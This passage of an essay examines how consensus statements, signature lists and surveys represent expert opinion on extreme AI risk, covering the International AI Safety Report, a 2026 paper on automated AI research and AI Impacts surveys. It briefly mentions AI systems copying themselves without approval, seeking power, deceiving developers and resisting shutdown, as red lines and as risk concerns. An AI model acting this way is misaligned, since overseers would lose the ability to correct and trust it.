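The authors could agree because they left room for different views. They wrote that AI might outperform people in many critical areas "within the current decade or the next", which in 2023 meant any time up to the end of the 2030s. Someone who expected this in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2038 could both sign. Many of the measures are also useful on several different accounts of what might go wrong. For example, authors could support incident reporting without agreeing on whether terrorists or uncontrolled AI systems were the greater danger.

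According to the press release, such a large and international group of experts had never before agreed on policy priorities for advanced AI. That may be true of a group this large, but scientists from China and the West had already agreed on two sets of recommendations at the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

### The International Dialogues and the Singapore Consensus

At the International Dialogues, small groups of senior scientists, mainly from China and Western countries, talk in private and then sign a joint statement. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who all co-wrote the *Science* paper, have convened them. At the first, held at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, participants asked developers to spend a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety, the same fraction as in that month's preprint. So the two texts are not independent evidence that a third is the right amount.

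In Beijing in March 2024, participants drew up a list of red lines for AI. Under these, an AI system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. It also should not deceive its makers about whether it could do any of these things. Later meetings in Venice (2024) and Shanghai (2025) also produced statements.

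Participants in the Dialogues speak for themselves, so they can agree on things that their governments have not. This makes the Dialogues useful for finding out what Chinese and American scientists both believe, but the agreements don't bind any government. A participant who objects can decline to sign, but the statement lists only those who signed, and readers don't learn what anyone opposed during the negotiations.

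The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) involved more people and had a narrower subject. More than 100 participants met in Singapore that April. The organisers, again including Bengio and Russell, circulated a draft based on the International AI Safety Report, revised it in response to comments, and published what they took to be points of broad agreement. They sorted research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems after deployment.

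The participants did not vote on each line, so the organisers had to judge what counted as broad agreement. Revisions removed signs of dissent from the text. Agreement was probably easier to reach on this subject because saying that a question deserves research commits people to very little. A company can support work on monitoring AI systems without promising to delay its next model, and a government can fund such work without giving up anything to a rival. The result is a good guide to what researchers should study, but readers can learn little from it about what the participants want governments to forbid.

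### The International AI Safety Report

Rules for commissioned reports are usually more explicit. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the principles and procedures for the first International AI Safety Report. Under these rules, Bengio, as chair, has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. The advisory panel comments on drafts but cannot veto a sentence. If a disagreement persists, panel members can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix.

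Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the panel, recorded his objections in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). He thought the general tone was too negative and might suggest that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. His objections did not change the main text, but readers can see that a panel member disagreed and why. The *Science* paper and the Dialogues' statements include no similar record of objections.

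The writers are also supposed to say where experts disagree. Computer Weekly treated this disagreement as the main news in its article on the interim report, *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. The interim report covered differing opinions on current capabilities and the likelihood of extreme risks.

A writing team of more than 30 people had full discretion over the content of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and the panel gave "technical feedback only". The reviewers included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For the previous edition, the writers considered comments from industry and from government nominees and adopted some. The UK government's statement that neither industry nor governments had influenced that edition's content can therefore only mean that they did not control it. The UK government's AI Security Institute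 also provides part of the report's secretariat.

Choosing what a report covers may matter as much as choosing its wording. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. After consulting widely, Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel on AI. A reader who worries mostly about bias could accept every sentence in the 2026 edition and still find it misleading about what matters.

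The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that he had been asked to make none in the interim edition. The 2026 edition instead describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. It does not say which mistake is worse. It also says that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. Nobody has to agree with all of it, which is strange for a document that many people cite as the expert consensus. The United States is not among the nominating countries it lists.

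### The September 2026 paper on automated AI research

Company insiders had reviewed the report, and in September 2026 some of them co-authored a paper with policy recommendations. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, seven of whom had also co-written the *Science* paper, including Hinton and Bengio. The others include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. These three signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so their companies have not promised anything. The Romanian site HotNews.ro reported in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* that LeCun took no part.

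The authors use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do the research faster. Whether this loop speeds up depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, every gain in efficiency also adds to the research effort. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, because new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about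 five weeks.

Many obstacles could hinder an intelligence explosion, and the authors review the evidence on each. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if research experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, but it is unclear whether they do. The authors also lack data on which research tasks will be hard to automate. The paper includes much of the sceptics' case against an intelligence explosion, which probably helped people with different expectations agree on the text.

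They were cautious about policy too. They said policymakers should urgently learn more about automated AI research, develop ways to constrain it and prepare society for its effects. But they said only that policymakers "should consider" most of the specific measures, including compulsory reporting, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and options to pause particular research. The *Science* paper had said that governments "must be prepared to" license and halt development.

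Both the company employees and the academics had reasons to want the softer wording, because the whole group worried that a government might use badly designed powers to slow every company except its favourite. The group published only the final text, so outsiders can't tell who asked for what.

The insiders did accept criticism of their own industry. The paper calls companies' voluntary reporting on automated research "incomplete and uneven", and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that report. The paper also relies on this reporting. Its figure for Anthropic, where AI systems did 26% of R&D work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, comes from the company, and Clark co-wrote another of the Anthropic sources. Relying on company figures is awkward for a paper that argues for independent checks, but without such checks nobody outside the companies has better numbers.

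The publisher's summary and an article about the paper left out some of its caution. The summary, on GovAI's page *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, lists "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" as an example of what policymakers should urgently prioritise, omitting the word "consider". Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported that according to the authors, AI models that can automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. The authors wrote "could", though Olson's article adds further down that they think it far from certain.

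### Line-by-line approval by governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gives governments much more power than any of these procedures do. Scientists write its long reports and draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line and must agree on the wording. The scientists attend and can resist changes that contradict the underlying report. Like the International AI Safety Report, the summary does not recommend policies.

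| Text | Who writes it | Who can block wording | What happens to dissent | Recommends policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* paper (2024) | 25 named authors | Any author, by threatening to withdraw | It does not appear | Yes |
| International Dialogues | Participants and organisers | Any participant, by threatening not to sign | It does not appear | Yes |
| Singapore Consensus (2025) | Organisers, after comments | The organisers decide | It does not appear | Research priorities only |
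| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Independent writing team | The chair has the final say | Panel members may ask for a printed note | No |
| Automated AI research paper (2026) | 22 named authors | Any author, by threatening to withdraw | Mixed evidence appears, but not who disagreed | Yes, mostly as options |
| IPCC summary | Scientists, then governments | Any government | Delegates mostly negotiate it away | No |

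The UK government said that the IPCC's practice had helped to inspire the principles for the AI report, but it left out the step in which governments approve the text. The IPCC has 195 member governments. If each had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence, the chance that nobody objected would be about 14% (0.99^195), compared with about 74% for a panel of 30. Delegates can keep a disputed sentence by agreeing on weaker or vaguer wording, but they sometimes remove material. In Berlin in 2014, governments took out figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the full report kept the analysis.

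In return, a government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later. No government has approved the findings of the International AI Safety Report. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, but they can still reject any of its findings without contradicting themselves. However, an IPCC assessment takes several years, and a summary of AI capabilities that took that long to negotiate would be out of date when it was published. Bengio's team published its second edition about a year after its first.

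The IPCC is also less open about its authors' interests than *Science* was. According to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a standing committee reviews IPCC disclosures in confidence, whereas the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The article recommends itemised public disclosure for the UN's AI panel.

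Before the UN panel began work, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise between a chair with the final say and a veto for every government. An advisory council would try to reach consensus on the panel's report, but a two-thirds majority could approve it if necessary. A single hostile member therefore could not block a finding, though the same majority could rewrite one by amending the report's wording. Members who disagreed could add notes of dissent.

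## What the signatures show about expert opinion

Only a few dozen people can write a consensus paper together, so people who want to show that AI experts in general are worried about extreme risk usually cite a long list of signatures. Such a list is good evidence of what the signers think, but much weaker evidence of what the rest of the field thinks, and in a large field the signers are only a small fraction.

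### The missing denominator

The number of signatures on a warning depends on the size of the field, the share of researchers who agree with it, and the share of those who sign. An outsider who knows only the size of the field and the number of signatures can't separate the two shares. If 1,000 researchers in a field of 50,000 sign, it could be that 2% of the field agrees and all of them signed. It could also be that 60% agree, which would be 30,000 researchers, and only about 3% of them signed, because the others were busy, disliked petitions or never saw the warning. Organisers could help by publishing how many people they invited and how many declined, but they seldom do.

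If people sign only what they believe, the list shows that at least 2% of this imaginary field agrees. That assumption is a little generous, since some signers of the pause letter rejected much of it. A minimum of 2% is enough to refute the claim that no serious researcher is worried, but it doesn't support the claim that most are.

The Oregon Petition on climate change is the best-known case of a long list of signatures that misrepresents opinion in a field. Arthur Robinson, a biochemist who ran the small Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, launched it in 1998 to oppose the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions. The signers declared that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that these gases were causing, or would cause, catastrophic heating of the atmosphere. More than 31,000 Americans eventually signed. But Robinson's institute accepted anyone with a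 bachelor's degree in a scientific subject, including engineers and doctors, and by its own count only 39 of the signers were climatologists. Roughly 10 million Americans held a suitable degree, so about 0.3% of those eligible signed.

In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman reported a survey in which 75 of 77 climatologists who published mainly on climate change said human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Someone can accept that people are warming the planet and still doubt that the result will be catastrophic, but a newspaper reader who saw only the 31,000 names would have badly misjudged what climatologists believed.

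The pause letter was also open to the public, so it has the same weakness. The Center for AI Safety's more selective list is more informative about AI researchers, but it doesn't show how many would have refused to sign.

Small collections of expert opinion can mislead in the same way. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that the group is unrepresentative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview,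 and members of safety teams were overrepresented.

### How much each extra name adds

Even if everyone in a field had signed or refused, a reader could still go wrong by treating each signer as a separate witness. The classic argument for counting heads comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that *n* people, where *n* is odd, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each person picks the right answer with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is then

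P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, this chance approaches certainty as the group grows. When each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, so a large group can be almost certain to get the answer wrong.

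Signed statements meet few of the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem. Nobody can sign against a statement, so the signatures can't show what most experts believe. The theorem assumes two possible answers, but "How large is the risk of extinction from AI?" has more. Nobody knows whether AI researchers are right more often than not about this kind of question, because there are no past cases to score them on.

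The assumption of independence causes the most trouble for a long list. Suppose *n* experts each give a numerical estimate, all the estimates have the same variance σ², and any two of them have correlation *r*. The variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If the experts were fully independent, the average of *m* estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent experts whose average would be as reliable:

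m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 experts and a correlation (r) of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Recruiting another 9,000 experts would barely increase it, because it can never exceed 1/r. If the correlation were only 0.01, the original 1,000 experts would count as about 91 independent ones.

Nobody has measured this correlation for views on extreme AI risk, so the figure of 10 is an illustration. The effective sample size shrinks when experts' errors are correlated, not whenever experts agree. Astronomers all agree that the Moon orbits the Earth, but each of them could check it, so they still count as many separate opinions. AI researchers could easily share errors, since many of them read the same few books, trained under the same professors and work at the same few companies. People who sign a public letter have also often seen which famous colleagues signed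 before them.

Language models may be an extreme case of agreement without independence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a standard survey question about extinction. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human experts give. These are not 241 independent opinions, because developers train their models on much of the same public text, including earlier surveys and many articles about them. The models may largely be repeating an already published number.

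An organiser who wants a list of signatures to carry more weight should look for signers who came to the subject from different backgrounds. An outsider could learn more about expert opinion from ten researchers in different countries and branches of science than from another thousand at the same few laboratories.

### What the surveys found

A list of signatures doesn't show how many experts were asked to sign and declined. Surveys partly solve this problem because their organisers know whom they asked. The largest series of surveys on this subject comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

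For the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. It had 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results, which cover the pace of AI progress as well as its effects. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who received this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A few very high estimates pulled the mean well above the median. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

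The fourth survey is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. The researchers answered it in December 2024, so their responses don't reflect the nearly two years of rapid progress that followed. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and heard from 2,052, about 10%. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580. The median answer to the extinction question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The rise in the mean is a better guide to how much opinion changed.

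| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six AI venues | 15% | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors at the same venues | About 10% | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Field, 2025 | 111 people, two-thirds of them academics | About 10% | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |

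Expert answers vary widely around these medians. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for the December 2024 answers, and takes them as evidence that the field can't agree on anything. That is too strong, since about half of the respondents put the risk at 10% or more, which few people would call negligible. Nor does the variation show that the experts think independently. With a correlation of 0.1, nine-tenths of the variation between experts is still individual, so 1,000 people could disagree widely and still have an effective sample size of about 10.

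People often simplify the question when they quote the result. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told the public affairs broadcaster TVW that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The respondents' 10% also includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

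These numbers also do not amount to support for a pause. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of respondents said a faster pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% chose the existing pace and 34% a slower one. More than 70% wanted more research on AI safety. So a researcher who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe might sign the Center for AI Safety's sentence but not the pause letter, and the survey suggests that there are many such researchers. In the newest poll, from October 2026, almost 40% favoured slowing the most advanced systems, but the publication Cybernews questioned only 103 researchers for it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

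### Who answers a survey

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply, and those who did may have been more worried than those who didn't. Grace addresses this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which deals mainly with the 2023 round. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents to attract those with no strong interest. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit at the questions on extinction. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%.

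We can still estimate how much the missing answers could change the result. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the case where worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others. In the December 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave catastrophe a probability of at least 10%. If *c* is the true share among everyone invited, then 3c/(3c + 1 − c) = 0.51, which makes *c* about 26%. That is half the reported figure, but it would still mean that about a quarter of those invited put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more.

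Self-selection can have much larger effects when people choose whether to show up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, who answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Before the event, their median answer was around 50%, against 5% among the researchers in the 2023 survey. The wording was slightly different and two years had passed, but the paper suggests that self-selection probably explains part of the gap. Open letters attract signers in much the same way as that event attracted its audience, so there is no reason to expect signers to have average views.

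The pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement could also have influenced survey respondents who signed neither, because AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey a few months after they were published. However, the two statements cannot have created the concern, because the median respondent already gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% probability in 2016.

The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the date by which machines were as likely as not to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. In 2023 the gap was even larger, at 69 years, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites it as a sign of how strongly framing affects such surveys. The answers about extinction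 varied less, with medians of 5% or 10% on every version in 2023, but they were inconsistent. The median was 5% for AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, but 10% on the version that asked only about people's inability to control AI causing it. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is one of the ways it could cause such a catastrophe.

An open-ended question can also produce a much lower level of concern. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. This appears to be the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which Grace criticises for its 4% response rate. The two results would be compatible even with perfect sampling, because someone can put the risk of extinction at 10% and worry more about something they think is certain. In the December 2024 survey,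 83% of respondents thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while under half thought the same of a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

### Why the experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes Severin Field's survey on the reasons behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

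The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those in the second expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they took catastrophic risk more seriously.

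Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think that a risk is real and that others exaggerate it. Someone could therefore sign a statement calling reducing the risk of extinction a global priority and still be quite sceptical.

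Field also tested how well respondents knew ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his results 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

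Field's data give only weak support for this. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme where Field did the work. He also gave respondents a short text to read, either one of three warnings or a news article that didn't mention extinction, and their opinions barely changed. If sceptics only needed to read a good argument, the effect would probably have been larger, although a five-minute text is a weak test.

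### What the signers are experts in

Another way to get better-informed answers is to ask only specialists in AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing how the others responded. Of its 272 experts, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years. They know the arguments much better than the average NeurIPS author. But few people spend years working on a risk they don't believe in, so the sample includes hardly anyone who studied the subject and found it unconvincing. Showing experts one another's answers may correct individual mistakes, but it also makes their answers less independent.

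Specialists in AI may know little about how a catastrophe would unfold, since training language models does not require expertise in epidemics or nuclear command. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, has argued that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the areas in which they expect it to happen, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

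Engineered viruses are a good test of this, because a few people have expertise in both AI and biology. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, has doctorates in microbiology and computer science. He told Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that designing such a virus was like building with Lego without instructions. He said the whole thing collapses if one step is out of order, and he thought failure was more likely than success. His opinion alone cannot settle the matter, but on that scenario it should count for more than the opinions of many signers who have never worked in a biology laboratory. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that claims about extinction are not scientific unless someone could prove them wrong.

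Expertise in a field also doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how accurately AI systems would solve a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% accuracy in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is a reason to distrust experts' numbers, but it doesn't support the view that experts are alarmist, because here they underestimated progress.

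### The case against extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, go further and argue that nobody knows enough to give a useful probability of extinction. They published their essay in 2024 and reposted it on AI as Normal Technology in September 2026 under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they write that estimates have become no more rigorous since then, although politicians and the public now give them far more attention.

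Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but no set of past events is similar enough to extinction by AI. People have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither helps us judge whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. For an asteroid strike, scientists can combine observations with well-tested physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The forecaster is left with personal judgement, and people tend to take a guess more seriously when it is expressed as a percentage.

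A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much in judging their estimate of extinction risk, because forecasts of rare events are hard to score. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of some disaster at 1% and another at 0.01%. The first estimate would begin to look implausible only after about 300 comparable cases without a disaster (0.99^300 is about 5%), and there will never be that many cases for human extinction.

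The published estimates support their complaint. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz compares two studies from 2023. In one, a group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. In the other, superforecasters, who have a strong forecasting record, gave a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction by the end of this century. The different outcomes and dates explain some of the gap, but surely not all of it. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement and called 10% "not unreasonable", added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)*.

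Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the expert panel that misjudged the programming problems. One response to their criticism is to forecast smaller disasters. Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters, in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens and learn something about how reliable the systems are. But a system that predicts industrial accidents well could still predict loss of control badly, and loss of control is the event that most worries the signers.

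If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument also undermines very low estimates. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million has no better set of past cases to draw on than someone who puts it at one in ten.

### LeCun and the Mozilla statement

Readers can't choose between these estimates by deferring to the most distinguished researchers either, because the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award disagree. Hinton and Bengio have become the most prominent scientists to warn of extinction, while Yann LeCun puts the chance at effectively zero.

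LeCun disagrees about what AI would want as well as what it could do. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that people seek dominance because evolution gave them that drive, and that intelligence alone would not produce it in a machine. Believers in instrumental convergence reply that an AI system would not need such a drive to seek power, because power would help it achieve almost any other goal. The number of Turing Award winners on each side does not settle this dispute.

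TVW quotes him calling the "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because everything people read and hear will reach them through AI. On this view, strict rules against extreme risk could make things worse if they left a few companies in charge of the technology.

The same fear lay behind a rival list, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which the non-profit Mozilla published on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley Park summit. LeCun and more than 70 others signed it at the launch, including Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning project, Google Brain. They said that "openness, transparency, and broad access" needed to be "a global priority", the phrase the Center for AI Safety had used five months earlier about reducing the risk of extinction. The signers accepted that malicious people could abuse openly available models, but said the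 same was true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny made technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

The Mozilla list shows that many knowledgeable people opposed one remedy for AI risk. It doesn't show that they thought the risk was small, and a person could sign both statements without contradiction. It also doesn't show how many people were asked to sign, so comparing the lengths of the two lists would reveal more about whom the organisers could reach than about the balance of opinion.

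### A worry can be respectable without being measured

Defenders of signed statements can accept most of these criticisms. The Center for AI Safety's statement gives no probability of extinction. Its organisers wanted to show that serious people were worried, which required only a certain number of credible signatories. Anyone who dismissed extinction as a subject for cranks had to explain why Hinton and Bengio had signed.

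Grace makes a similar case for her surveys. Even rough guesses from researchers are enough to show that some people who work in AI are worried. Many people had assumed that none were, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, and thinks the exact numbers matter less than the need to analyse the risk properly. She adds that governments cannot avoid guessing, because a decision to leave a technology alone also depends on a guess about what it will do.

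Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes its citizens an explanation for its policies, especially those that impose large and uneven burdens. If it stopped companies from releasing open models, for instance, it would have to justify the loss to the people who use them, and "a thousand experts are worried" would not be enough. They ask readers to imagine that the two of them had predicted, with 80% confidence, that aliens would land within ten years. They say people would ask to see the evidence before acting on that number. A list of signatures from people who build AI systems is a good reason to ask for the evidence on AI, and for a government to fund the collection of more, but a decision to ban anything should depend on that evidence.

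## How expert warnings affect the public and trust in scientists

A statement signed by experts can change the minds of people who read about it, even if the signatures are a poor measure of what the field thinks. Whether it does depends on how readers respond to the experts' concern and whether they still trust those experts afterwards. Researchers have tested this mostly on climate change, where scientists agree far more than they do about AI.

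### The gateway belief model

According to the gateway belief model, people's beliefs about what scientists think influence their own beliefs. Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested the model experimentally in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). Suppose a woman guesses that 70% of climate scientists think people are causing climate change, and then reads that the figure is 97%. Under the model, she raises her estimate, which makes her surer that climate change is real and human-made, and more worried about it. Her belief and worry then make her more willing to support public action. *The gateway (mis)belief model* describes the step from estimate to belief as a mental shortcut, in which people assume that "consensus implies correctness" without examining the evidence.

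In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) measured each of these outcomes in 10,527 people. They randomly assigned a third to read that 97% of climate scientists agree human-caused climate change is happening. Another third read both this and that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day. To disguise the study's purpose, the researchers then had everyone read about the film *Dune 2* before answering questions about climate change.

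The table gives the effect of the 97% message as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column converts *d* into a percentage, assuming answers follow a bell curve. That percentage would be 50% if the message had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | 95% interval | Share of control group below the average reader of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
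| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 | 68% |
| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 51% |

The data are weak evidence against the message having an effect on support for action. They were about 1.6 times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. Some other experiments, mostly American, have found an effect.

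The last step is the weakest partly because the effect shrinks at every step. Belief in human causes rose about a fifth as much as the estimate of agreement (0.10 against 0.47). If support for action rose a fifth as much as belief, the effect would be 0.02, which is what the experiment found. The match may be a coincidence, because Većkalov and colleagues did not measure every belief beforehand and could not model the chain of effects.

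Another reason is that a fact about the climate doesn't settle what to do about it. Someone can accept that people are warming the planet and still oppose a carbon tax because of what it would cost them. Većkalov and colleagues asked only whether society should do more or less to reduce climate change. It is easy to answer "more", yet reading one sentence still barely changed the answers.

Adding the sentence about a crisis did not change participants' belief in a crisis, worry or support for action. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that participants may already have known the 88% figure, since they underestimated it by only four points on average, compared with twelve for the 97% figure. Agreement of 88% may also be too far from unanimity to persuade people.

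Both explanations suggest that the same method is less likely to work for AI. No claim about extreme AI risk has close to 97% support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts to choose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most over five years. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%. An organiser could truthfully say that about half of the AI researchers in a recent survey saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but readers who had assumed that nearly all of them did would lower their estimates.

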